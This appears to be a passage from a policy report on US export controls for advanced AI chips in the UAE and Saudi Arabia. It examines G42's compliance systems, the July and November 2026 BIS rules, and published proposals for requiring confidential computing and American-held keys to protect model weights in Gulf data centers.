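The list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations. It also includes two Emirati companies, G42 (with its subsidiary G42 Cloud) and Core42. The rest of the list is eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. MGX, another Emirati company, still needs licenses, but BIS has promised to view its applications favorably.

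Including the military is a problem for anyone worried about the host state, because it lets Emirati agencies lawfully buy the same kinds of processors that would protect American models on the campus and take them apart at leisure.

The approvals for the eight American companies have no expiry date, but the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS writes that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. A new headquarters address would leave the machines in Abu Dhabi and subject to Emirati law.

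BIS justifies the change by citing the two countries' military ties, the UAE's own export controls, and the American export control officer stationed there. These are reasons to think the UAE will keep chips from reaching the wrong buyer. The rule sets no security standard for data centers and no requirements for model weights, enclaves, or keys. It is weaker on security than the 2024 program, which at least required a cybersecurity plan.

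Some controls still apply under the new rule. BIS notes that being on the list does not override the export regulations' separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that, under BIS guidance from May, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China still need a license for advanced chips. An Abu Dhabi subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore cannot use the rule.

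Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which had seats on the committee for the 2024 program, have no stated role.

### What happens to the old conditions

The July rule probably also ended the security conditions that G42 had accepted in November 2025. Under the "Terminating license conditions" paragraph of BIS's licensing regulations, exporters and foreign buyers "are no longer bound" by the conditions they agreed to if goods shipped under a license later become available without one. The 2024 data center program has a matching clause.

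G42 has been able to receive these chips without a license since 10 July. On a plain reading, any conditions on its earlier shipments lapsed that day. BIS might argue that the chips are not license-free, because most other buyers in the UAE still need permission. That argument seems strained for chips that G42 itself holds, but BIS does not appear to have addressed the question publicly.

Despite the lapse, G42 remains liable for any breach before July and still cannot send the chips on to China. This paragraph covers only license conditions, so it would not end a promise that G42 or the UAE made in another document, such as the agreement between the two governments. But if the November licenses did require enclaves and American-held keys, G42 could probably have stopped using both in July without breaking its export license.

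The rule also gives BIS fewer chances to attach conditions to licenses, because BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer applications a year. BIS could still add a technical requirement to G42's entry on the list. The rule already allows approvals to vary by company, and BIS could make the change without public consultation, as it did when it issued the rule. But the change would have to be public, and it would come after BIS had told the UAE that it trusted these companies.

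### The rule of November 2026

The latest change sharpens the contrast between computing power and model weights. On 19 November 2026, BIS's interim rule on remote access took effect, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is tiny compared with the Abu Dhabi campus. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license.

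The new control falls under a group of restrictions that the July rule kept in place, so it should also apply to G42 and the American companies in the UAE. If G42 wanted to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company, it would again need a license from BIS, which could attach conditions.

According to Morrison Foerster, however, the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights. The annex's limits on storage and interfaces applied only to models in that classification, so they no longer apply to anything. BIS had not enforced the control on weights since May 2025. Before the repeal, a later administration could have revived it by changing enforcement policy, but it would now have to write a new rule.

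BIS has now given up another way to require confidential computing, through export controls on model weights. An American developer sending a model to Abu Dhabi exports a file as well as using imported chips. With a working control on weights, BIS could have approved the file's export only if the developer kept it inside enclaves and held the keys in the United States. The duty would then have fallen on the American developer, which has the most direct control over the encryption, whoever owned the servers. In the UAE, BIS has also given up the chip license for the companies most likely to host or run frontier models.

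### Where a condition could still be, or still go

The November 2025 licenses or the security terms between the US and the UAE might contain a confidential-computing requirement, and nobody without access to them can rule it out. OpenAI has its own reasons to protect its models and could have required enclaves in its contracts with G42, but that would not be a government requirement, and the two companies could change it themselves. BIS's public case for trusting the UAE is weak evidence against a secret requirement, because it cites alliances and inspections but not American-held keys, which the government would have had good reason to mention if it had secured them.

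The July rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licenses. Any conditions from November 2025 should still bind it, and BIS can put new ones on its next shipments. If Washington wanted to test a confidential-computing requirement through ordinary licensing, Humain would be the easier place to start.

In the UAE, the best opportunity to require confidential computing will come when G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. If G42 has to reapply, BIS can make enclaves and American-held keys a condition of renewal. BIS has bargaining power because G42 still wants to buy chips. The regulations do not provide for old license conditions to come back into force, so a new requirement would cover the machines already in Abu Dhabi only if G42 agreed to include them.

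## What have Gulf operators built, and who checks it?

Two Gulf operators, G42 in Abu Dhabi and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, have security systems with some public documentation. Both systems control who can access American chips and what people use them for. Neither operator has announced that it runs hosted models in enclaves or that anyone in the United States holds the keys, so on the public evidence neither meets the proposed condition.

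Much of the detail comes from *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by Alvarez & Marsal consultants who worked on both systems. They disclose that their practice is KAUST's outside security consultant, with the Commerce Department's approval, and that they helped design and implement G42's system while at another firm. They also want outside consultants to have a permanent role in such deals. Their praise for the two systems therefore deserves some skepticism, but their admissions about the systems' limits are more credible than a critic's would be.

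### What G42 already operates

G42 runs controlled American chips under a compliance system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). The State Department described the RTE as "already operational" in an April 2026 statement, which UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* reprints. G42 (2025) announced that the chips it was licensed to buy that November would run under the RTE and the system had approval under BIS guidelines. BIS has not published the standard it applied.

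Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) gives the most concrete account of G42's data centers. G42 built them with only Western hardware, to avoid Chinese back doors. The servers are physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so an intruder who breaks into the cooling controls can't easily reach the servers. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and Chinese nationals may not work there. It uses software to monitor everything that happens inside and watches for anomalies, such as a jump in computing that might mean a customer is training a very large model.

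G42 also lists strict limits on who can log in, continuous logging, and controls aligned with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security measures for federal computer systems. This is a looser commitment than passing an audit against the catalog.

Semafor also mentions "military-level FIPS 140-2 encryption." FIPS 140-2 is a US standard for encryption hardware and software. A company can meet it while holding every key itself, so meeting it doesn't establish who could decrypt a model in Abu Dhabi.

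### What G42 has only announced

In early 2026, G42 declared its "intent" to add the Assurance Compute Framework. G42 says the framework will verify where the chips are and who physically controls them. It says a "common operating picture" will continuously show the chips' location and authorized use, and cryptographic tracking will record how much computing the clusters do, down to individual tokens. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

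Sources disagree about how much of this exists. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* describes the common operating picture in the present tense, as something that gives American partners visibility over the chips. The State Department's April statement described G42 and its partners as still "exploring" it. The State Department had good reason to promote the project, so its more modest account is probably closer to the truth, at least as of April.

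Alvarez & Marsal goes further than the embassy and credits the framework with two finished AI models, Jais 2 and Med42, but both came out before G42 announced it. Med42 was released in October 2023 and Jais 2 in December 2025, while G42's announcement refers to the UAE's place in Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership that the country joined in January 2026. G42 may have built the models under the older RTE. But anyone can download Jais 2's weights, so building it didn't test whether G42 can keep weights secret.

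The framework, if G42 builds it, should help against chip diversion and unauthorized remote access. A missing chip would fail its location check, and a large unauthorized customer would show up in the usage records. Neither check would detect someone copying a model's weights, because copying moves no chips and generates no tokens.

### The outside consultant at KAUST

The GPU section of KAUST's supercomputer, Shaheen III, is the fastest machine in the Middle East and ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. According to Alvarez & Marsal, its controls derive directly from the conditions of its BIS export license. KAUST had used a committee to evaluate research computing projects since 2009, and it added end-use screening, data rules, and controls on AI models.

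KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* also requires anyone who wants a high-performance GPU, even for a desktop workstation, to submit a form for export-compliance staff to review before the purchase.

The model that Alvarez & Marsal describes is unusual in using an outside consultant, an independent firm that takes part from the design stage, keeps checking once the machine is running, and reports on compliance. KAUST's license gave the Commerce Department a say in who fills this role. Outside checking is a real advantage over a system in which the operator monitors itself, but the paper contains no audit findings and treats accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules for such consultants as open questions.

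The KAUST system also deals with a different threat. Its users are researchers in fields such as climate modeling and genomics, and the main worry is that one of them will misuse the machine or pass a model trained on it to China. The university itself is trusted, whereas an American company hosting its model in Abu Dhabi also needs protection from the operator.

### Could the operator still read a hosted model?

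G42 could almost certainly copy a model running on an ordinary server under the RTE. The access rules reduce the number of G42 employees who could read the server's memory, and the logs might record it if one did. But G42 decides who gets administrator access, and it keeps the logs. If its chairman, the Emirati national security adviser, wanted a copy of a model, people who work for him would run all of those controls.

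G42 might be using Nvidia's protection without advertising it. Alvarez & Marsal lists hardware attestation and confidential computing among the tools that can strengthen such a system, but does not report that either operator uses them. It also lists protecting trained weights among the problems "not yet solved by the field". This comes from people who worked on both systems, so it is fairly strong evidence that neither solves the problem. Of the two dangers they consider, an enclave would help with theft of the file but not with distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers.

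The closest thing to attestation in G42's plans is the common operating picture, which would give American partners information about the chips. G42 calls this information "verifiable", and some of it could come from statements signed by the hardware. But the announced contents are location, control and authorized use, not the software each server has loaded. At KAUST, people provide the assurance. A consultant can find out whether guards check badges, which no chip can do, but would probably miss an administrator copying memory.

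Nobody has published who holds the encryption keys in either system. Alvarez & Marsal seems to favor local control. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all customers, and the consultants present protection from such cutoffs as an advantage of computing under an institution's own control. Holding the keys in the United States would deliberately restore that risk.

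### What such a system costs

Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a typical large program starting from scratch would need 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified production at scale. It puts the cost at a single-digit percentage of everything the owner spends to build and run the program. On a $10 billion program, that is $100 million to $900 million. The biggest expenses are the initial design, outside consultants, and the staff and systems for oversight and reporting. The scarcest resource is people who understand export law, AI security and cloud engineering at once.

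These are rough figures from a firm that sells the service. They cover a whole compliance program and don't separate out confidential computing, so nobody can use them to estimate what the proposed condition would cost. KAUST and G42 may be poor guides to what others would face, since the consultants acknowledge that both had years to plan, individually negotiated licenses, and backing from heads of state.

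Other operators could soon face these costs. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's reading of the July rule, predicts that the measures Emirati companies have already developed will shape what Washington asks of others in the region. Alvarez & Marsal reports that BIS has referred to G42's framework as a model for future license conditions. If Humain started from scratch when it was approved in November 2025, then by that estimate it would finish between November 2026 and November 2028. An operator that copied the published parts of the RTE would spend that time and money but could still read its tenants' models.

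### Who would notice a breach?

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington promised that the RTE would have regular audits, third-party validation, and active oversight by both governments. Neither government appears to have published any results. G42 has hired US Defense Department contractors to test its defenses, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions*. That is good practice, but the contractors were working for G42 and looking for ways that outsiders, "the Chinese or others", could get in.

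Microsoft has some power to check as well. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a board seat, and The Next Web reports that the deal gave it audit rights over how G42 used the technology. Microsoft has reason to look for theft because it puts valuable technology in Emirati data centers, but as an investor in G42 it would lose money if it found any.

How likely these people are to catch a breach depends on what kind it is. A large forbidden training run would keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so G42's monitoring should detect it. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes and very little computing. The transfer might appear in the network logs, but carrying the model out on a drive would not. G42 would see any evidence first, and if G42 or the Emirati state were responsible, the US government might learn of the theft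 only when the model appeared elsewhere. If the same model also ran in American data centers, investigators would then have to work out which copy had leaked.

Attestation would give the American key holder some evidence that does not depend on the honesty of G42's staff, but mainly when a server starts. It would not detect someone later copying the weights out of a machine that had passed.

BIS would struggle to fill the gap with inspectors. When G42 gained license-free access in July 2026, the agency's head was calling its enforcement arm understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Alvarez & Marsal warns against setting conditions that American agencies lack the intelligence capacity to verify.

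### How far the threat of ending chip supply reaches

Morgan Lewis notes that even after the July rule, US law still punishes evasion, conspiracy, and helping someone else break the export rules. It also forbids dealing in controlled items while knowing of a violation, and awareness of a "high probability" of one counts as knowing. If G42 sent a rack of servers to China, an American supplier that learned of it could not simply keep servicing the hardware.

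These duties are much clearer for chips than for models. BIS stopped enforcing its export control on model weights in May 2025, so an Emirati employee who copied an American model inside Abu Dhabi might breach a contract and steal a trade secret without clearly breaking an export rule. Just Security argues that the July rule may make weights harder to protect because it reduces the US government's visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of G42, which would restore some of that authority.

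The stronger sanction is to stop selling chips, and it has worked before. The Next Web counts three escalating concessions G42 made to keep buying American chips, including removing Huawei's equipment and building monitoring to Washington's specification. Washington has also shown that it will withhold chips. In October 2025, it approved exports to the UAE only for American companies and left G42 waiting, Semafor reported.

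G42 has few ways around a cutoff. AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, the other chip makers it has courted, are all American. Huawei is the obvious alternative. Alvarez & Marsal reports that the company extended a cloud service for AI models to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in April 2026 and has announced a cluster of 500,000 AI processors. But Huawei is still far from replacing Nvidia across a 5-gigawatt campus.

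Chips wear out and newer ones overtake them, so a buyer has to keep purchasing them to stay competitive. The threat to withhold new chips works slowly, however, because installed machines would run for years. Carrying it out would also hurt OpenAI and other American tenants. In an April statement, the State Department called the American commitment to supply chips "ironclad", though it added that the UAE must show "demonstrable security compliance".

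How well the threat of a chip cutoff deters weight theft depends heavily on detection. Suppose the UAE's loss from a cutoff would be ten times the value of a stolen model. A government weighing only those two amounts would still expect to gain by stealing if it put its chance of being caught below 10%. It might well believe the chance is that low for secretly copying a single model. Diverting tens of thousands of chips is much harder to hide.

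Punishment after a theft would not get the model back. The stolen copy would lose value as developers released better models, but until then the thief could keep running it on chips already in the country.

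## What do the published proposals ask for?

None of the proposals compared here would make enclaves, attestation and American-held keys a binding condition of a foreign chip deal. The closest is a short comment to the Commerce Department from December 2025, in which a researcher asks officials only to consider whether the hardware supports confidential computing. The better-known proposals are mostly about keeping chips and computing power away from China, and they rely on security standards, ownership rules and reporting.

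### Standards, ownership rules and inspections

On 16 May 2025, the day after the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, offered a test for judging such deals. Both were then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They look at the number of chips, who receives them, what the host gives in return, and the security measures. On security, they suggest that:

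- companies receiving large shipments cut ownership and financial ties to China, Russia and other adversaries, and remove those countries' technology;
- large data centers that develop or run advanced models follow the National Security Agency's guidance and match the security that federal contractors need for unclassified data;
- Chinese customers may not use the chips remotely for advanced training, military or intelligence work;
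- companies get US permission before passing chips on, and report regularly on where the chips are and how they protect them.

The host government would back these measures with legal guarantees. If it broke those guarantees, the United States could refuse future export licenses, making it harder for the host to replace its AI chips, which last only three to five years.

Theft of American technology is one of the dangers on this list, but the operator would run most of the controls against it, as in G42's existing system. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy come closest to addressing this problem by suggesting that large shipments go to joint ventures with American companies or to those companies' subsidiaries. Washington could then hold a company responsible under American law, though the machines would still be subject to Emirati law. The main sanction in their proposal has also lost force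 since July 2026, because G42 and the large American tenants no longer need licenses for the UAE.

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, responded to a Commerce Department consultation on the American AI Exports Program. The program offers selected packages of American technology federal financing, faster export licensing and diplomatic support. IFP wants Commerce to set basic guardrails for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to a lot of advanced computing. Exporters would submit a security plan, certify what the chips are for, keep them at the approved site, and record every shipment. BIS could inspect the facilities and ask for the records at any time. For riskier destinations, IFP would add stricter federal security standards and chips that can verify their location. Companies that met the guardrails could have their license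 applications processed faster.

IFP says the guardrails should protect "frontier model weights" hosted abroad, but it doesn't include confidential computing among them. Elsewhere in the document, IFP presents confidential computing as a way to reassure foreign customers about their own data and as part of a testing kit. With the kit, a partner government could evaluate a closed American model on machines in its own country without seeing the weights, and IFP points to a Google product that already works this way. IFP therefore accepts that an enclave can hide weights from a foreign government, but it doesn't ask for one where the government might have a reason to steal them.

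Two of IFP's other choices would also leave gaps. IFP would keep small exports almost free of restrictions, which makes sense for preventing diversion but not weight theft, since one server can hold a whole model. It also advises the program not to spend its resources on the Gulf, where American companies are already expanding, so the program's guardrails might never apply to the Abu Dhabi campus.

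### Larger allowances for more secure chips

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of IFP, is the most detailed attempt to write a hardware feature into an export rule. Rebuilding.tech published it as part of the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook. Under the rules at the time, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Burga would cut this to 200 in less trusted countries, which would have included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Companies there could import the full 1,700 only if the chips carried a new "High Security" certificate from BIS.

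To earn the certificate, a chip would need at least one of two features. The first would let the exporter and BIS check regularly, such as every month, that the chip had not moved to a forbidden destination. The second would make the chip much less useful for forbidden work, for instance by slowing it down when an operating license expired. Either feature would have to resist or reveal tampering and be expensive to defeat. The chip maker would have to prove this to BIS, which could later revoke the certificate.

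These features protect against smugglers and forbidden users. An administrator in Abu Dhabi could still copy a model from a certified chip that was where it should be. An expiring license resembles key release because someone outside the data center can stop the machine from working, but it locks the chip and leaves the weights readable while the chip runs. The full allowance of 1,700 H100s is also small by Gulf standards, at less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from the campus's first 200 megawatts. The country tiers came from the Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since dropped.

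The method is still useful for confidential computing, and Burga cites a relevant precedent. In 2016, BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the exporter encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud companies now sell storage and transfer services that comply. The same logic seems to apply to an encrypted model file stored in Abu Dhabi with its keys in the United States. But running the model there means decrypting it there, so BIS would have to extend the exemption to data that is readable only inside an attested enclave.

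Congress has also concentrated on chips. The Cipher Brief reported that after the May 2025 deals, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails", and senators wanted to stop technology leaking to China and Russia. The Chip Security Act, which had passed committee by July 2026, would mainly require checks on where chips are. According to Alvarez & Marsal, its sponsor has a more ambitious idea, in which chips would run only with a time-limited, hardware-enforced cryptographic license. This license, too, would control use of the chip rather than the model.

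### Where confidential computing appears

Jang (2025), in *American AI Exports Program Comments*, answered the same consultation as IFP but began with the security of model weights. Jang, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, assumes the attacker is a local operator or a state with administrative or physical access to the machines, which fits the Gulf case. The comment recommends that Commerce consider confidential computing on the AI chip itself, not only on the server's main processor, when evaluating export packages. The executive order behind the program already requires every package to include measures to secure AI models, so Commerce could probably do this without new powers.

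As written, the factor would change little. It concerns whether the hardware supports the protection, which an operator can leave off. Nvidia has shipped the feature since July 2023, so many bids that use its recent chips would score the same. Jang does not say who should hold the keys or check the attestations. Jang is also more confident that the protection can withstand attackers with physical access than the published attacks on this hardware justify.

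Jang's other suggestions would make an actual license condition easier to write. Officials could ask how hard the chip maker has tried to break its own protection through bug bounties, outside audits and hired attackers. Commerce could also support a technical standard. The US government's guidance on confidential computing covers only ordinary processors, and no international standard covers AI chips, so a license that required "confidential computing" today would have to define the term itself.

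The definition matters because a loosely worded condition could let an operator comply by using a weaker version of the system. Jang notes that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one such version, a fallback for AI chips without their own enclave, in which a protected program on the main processor passes the work to the chip. They admit that this "is not airtight".

Alvarez & Marsal treats confidential computing as a supporting measure. Its July 2026 paper sorts the dangers into access, diversion, misuse and weak verification, and proposes six groups of controls, from building security to continuous monitoring. Attestation and enclaves would strengthen every group. But a cloud company that cannot see its customers' data must still know who they are and what they do. It could learn what they do by reading their inputs and outputs, but that would destroy their privacy. The consultants hope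 that measuring a job's behavior can reveal enough without exposing its content, though they consider the problem only partly solved.

Their main concern about weights is that someone will export a trained model, so they address it with supply-chain controls. They would also have the government set the outcomes and let each operator choose how to achieve them. A Gulf operator could then offer guards and logs even where an enclave was needed. However, they say that checks on higher-risk sites will have to cover methods as well as outcomes, which leaves room for an enclave requirement.

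*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), instead proposes using Exports Program money to cover part of the extra cost of confidential cloud services for sensitive work such as health and defense. Here the technology would protect a foreign government's data from the American cloud company, which reverses the usual roles. The money would also be too little to sway Abu Dhabi. By IFP's figures, the two agencies likely to finance the program have about $305 billion for everything they do over six years. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

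Security specialists rank confidential computing higher. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights, as Jang quotes it, found "overwhelming consensus" among experts that confidential computing is important for models that need SL4 or SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists. It ranks confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the researchers who wrote it work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI companies. The paper sets out an agenda for research and investment and does not propose an export rule.

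*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), first recommends a standard that a license could refer to. IAPS wants governments to start with current best practice and work up to defenses against the most capable states. Governments could then write the standard into export requirements. The four recommendations don't mention confidential computing, but it would be an obvious candidate for the standard's upper levels.

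### What AI developers have said

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for most of the technology a year before the Gulf deals. It asks for GPUs that can prove they are genuine and unaltered, and for model weights that stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. The encryption could also be tied to particular GPUs, so that only authorized parties' machines could decrypt the weights. OpenAI did not say who should decide which parties are authorized, or which country that decision-maker should be in.

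In the same text, OpenAI assumed that a cloud company's engineers and technicians might turn hostile, or that an attacker might recruit them or steal their passwords. It wanted to keep the weights out of these workers' reach. It also suggested research into remote switches that could isolate a data center or wipe its data. At the time, it called confidential computing for GPUs "still nascent" and warned that it might not succeed.

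Other developers have taken similar positions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, lists AI chips with confidential computing among the protections for its most capable models, according to Jang. Both link the technology to how dangerous a model is, and neither calls for extra protection when a model runs in the Gulf instead of the United States.

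OpenAI has also published security principles for OpenAI for Countries, the program that includes Stargate UAE. It promises "hardware-backed security" and says that nobody will have access to its models without its direct approval. It will review the risks before each new deployment, because some models may be unsuitable for some locations. If the approval rule applies strictly to G42's administrators, it is hard to see how OpenAI could run a model on an ordinary server there. But "hardware-backed security" could mean either an enclave or a separate device that stores keys. OpenAI does not say where the keys will be or who outside the company will check, and it can change the principles at any time.

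### The proposals compared

| Text | Lever | Attacker assumed | Technical measures | Key holder | Who verifies | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Future licenses | China and other adversaries; a host company that diverts chips | NSA guidance, contractor-level security | Unspecified | US government, using host reports | Absent |
| IFP | Faster licensing, federal support | Smugglers, adversaries, misusers | Federal security standards, location checks | Unspecified | BIS inspections | Absent from the guardrails; recommended for customers' data and model testing |
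| rebuilding.tech | Larger license-free allowance | Smugglers and forbidden users | Location checks, expiring chip licenses, tamper resistance | Unspecified | BIS, on the chip maker's evidence | Absent |
| Jang | Selection for federal support | Local operator or host state | Enclaves on the AI chip | Unspecified | Unspecified; suggests outside testing | Recommended as a factor |
| Alvarez & Marsal | License terms, program entry, enforcement | Adversaries using the site or taking chips and models | Six groups of controls, including attestation | Unspecified | Independent consultant, reporting to government | Recommended as support |
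| CNAS | Finance | American cloud company or government | Confidential cloud services | Unspecified | Unspecified | Recommended for some foreign data |
| IAPS | A standard for export and procurement rules | China, Russia | Protection against leaks, tampering and weight theft | Unspecified | Unspecified | Absent from the recommendations |
| Gekker and colleagues | Public and private investment | Capable states, criminals, AI agents | Enclaves, tamper-proof weight module | Unspecified | Audits of AI companies | Recommended |
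| OpenAI, 2024 | Voluntary research | Hackers and data center insiders | Attested GPUs, encrypted weights | "Authorized parties" | Audits against AI-specific standards | Recommended |
| OpenAI, terms abroad | The company's own decision to deploy | Insiders, hackers, supply-chain attackers | "Hardware-backed security" | Unspecified | OpenAI | Possible, but not named |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Voluntary design | Whoever runs the infrastructure | Enclaves, attestation, key release | Several options | Developer, with code open to audit | Recommended |

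### Putting the condition together

The three-part condition combines ideas from several sources. The enclaves and attestation come from developers and security researchers. Burga's contribution is the idea of giving companies easier access to chips if they accept a certified hardware feature. The threat to future licenses comes from Carnegie's test, and the idea of using inspectors comes from IFP and Alvarez & Marsal.

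American-held keys have the least support. None of the texts in the table requires the keys to stay in the United States, although OpenAI's idea of authorized machines and the key service in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design would both allow this. This is a large gap because Washington could not withhold keys held by a service in Abu Dhabi.

A license combining these parts could require certain American models to run only in enclaves that receive their keys from the United States. An independent assessor would test the arrangement and report to BIS, which could inspect the site and suspend the license.

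Even for this short version, the proposals do not say who would decide which models it covers, and BIS repealed its classification for advanced model weights in November 2026. They also do not say who would keep the list of approved firmware up to date. If BIS did, a slow update could leave a known security hole open or lock out a newly repaired server. If the developer did, BIS would need a way to see the list. The proposals also leave open whether a company or a government agency would hold the key, which would affect how much a Gulf customer could rely on the service.

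### Would developers protect the weights without being told to?

Developers have good reasons to use confidential computing. If a frontier model were stolen, its developer could lose customers and competitors could get the results of expensive research. IAPS estimates that the computing, data and labor behind a frontier model's weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were backing confidential computing for AI chips by May 2024, though no export rule required it. It reduces the output of a well-configured Blackwell server by only a few percent.

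The argument for a mandate is that a theft would also harm national security and the developer's competitors. IAPS points out that private companies do not bear that harm themselves, so they will probably spend too little on preventing a breach.

A made-up example shows when a requirement would matter. Suppose a developer uses $5 billion of computing a year in the Gulf, and enclaves cost it 3% of that, or $150 million, but lower the yearly chance of theft by four percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, enclaves save it an average of $80 million a year, so it is better off without them. If the theft would also do $4 billion of damage to everyone else, the total saving averages $240 million a year, and the country is better off with them. But if the developer's own loss were $5 billion, enclaves would save it an average of $200 million a year, and it would buy them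 without a rule.

The case for a mandate therefore depends on how the damage from theft divides between the developer and everyone else, which depends on who steals the model. A rival that sold the stolen model would take the developer's customers, while an intelligence service that used it quietly for hacking might do the developer almost no harm. Theft by a host state would probably be more like the intelligence service's, so the developer has the least incentive to guard against the attacker that most worries US officials in the Gulf.

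Competition makes this worse. In a March 2025 submission to the White House's AI planning process, IFP (2025) called the industry's low spending on security "a clear market failure". A developer that spent enough to stop China's best hackers could fall behind its rivals, and a rule that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage. IFP was writing about data centers in the United States, where it proposed that the government offer faster permits and financing in return for security commitments. In the Gulf, the natural thing to offer would be access to chips, but the companies listed in the July 2026 rule already have that.

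Another question is who judges the risk. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not report a significant breach in 2023 to the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but it decided by itself whether the theft was a national security matter, and it could do the same after an incident in Abu Dhabi.

Some supporters of hardware security object to a mandate. Burga warns that a blanket requirement could force companies to adopt mechanisms before they work well, and prefers to reward companies for trying. He makes an exception for well-understood mechanisms that existing chips can support. By that test, inference on a single eight-GPU Blackwell server looks ready for a requirement, while training across a large cluster does not. IFP said in its March 2025 submission that confidential computing was not yet robust enough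 for whole clusters.

A rule could also lead developers to do only what it requires. OpenAI argued in 2024 that individual controls will fail and that safety depends on several layers. A developer that would have added its own monitoring and tamper detection might skip them once it had satisfied BIS. Writing the rule around results would reduce this danger, but an understaffed agency would find it harder to enforce.

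A careful developer would probably switch on the protection in Abu Dhabi anyway, although no developer has published how it protects its weights there. A mandate would add more where the developer's interests differ from the US government's. Holding the keys near the servers makes the service more reliable, so a developer has a commercial reason to move them to the Gulf. It also gains little from showing its attestation records to the government, and it may not want to offend a host that supplies the building, the power and much of the money. The strongest case is for a narrow duty to keep the keys in the United States and give BIS those records, with the engineering left to the developer. The duty would fall on the American company, not on G42, and after the November repeal BIS would need a new rule to impose it.

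## Should frontier training stay in the United States while protected inference goes abroad?

Several of the proposals point toward a compromise in which American developers would train new frontier models at home and serve the finished ones from enclaves in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. This is a sensible default because a training site has more to steal and is harder to protect. But much of the work of building a new model is now inference, so a site that only runs inference could still hold a developer's newest unreleased weights. A rule about which models may leave the country would probably work better than a rule about whether chips abroad are used for training or inference.

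The US government nearly put this split into practice in January 2025. The annex to the Diffusion Rule barred approved companies from training a covered model, "in whole or in part", outside a list of close allies. They could fine-tune one elsewhere, using up to 25% of the computing operations used to train the original. They could also still run inference abroad, and BIS wrote that it would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

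### Why training is the part to keep

An inference server needs the model's weights and a program to run them. A training cluster also holds training data, training code and records of the developer's experiments. Someone who stole only the weights could run one model until it went out of date, while someone who stole the rest could build new ones. The records of the many failed attempts are valuable too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs.

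Training is also harder to run inside an enclave, because Blackwell's protection blocks the direct transfers between servers that large runs depend on. Changes to the training software are another problem. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model made for the programming tool Cursor, describes engineers replacing parts of the training program while the run continued. Each change would give the program a new fingerprint, which someone would have to approve before the key service accepted it, whereas an inference program can stay the same for weeks.

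A training cluster does not need to be near its users. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of IFP argues that because these clusters can go wherever there is power, the government should create zones in the United States for sites of at least 5 gigawatts. The same reasoning applies to other countries, so a Gulf state with spare power could use it to ask for the training clusters.

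Researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, an AI policy publication, that it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models trained abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies can do less there to prevent or investigate theft. This risk is a good reason to keep training in the United States, but it also applies to finished models run abroad.

### Counting chips to limit training

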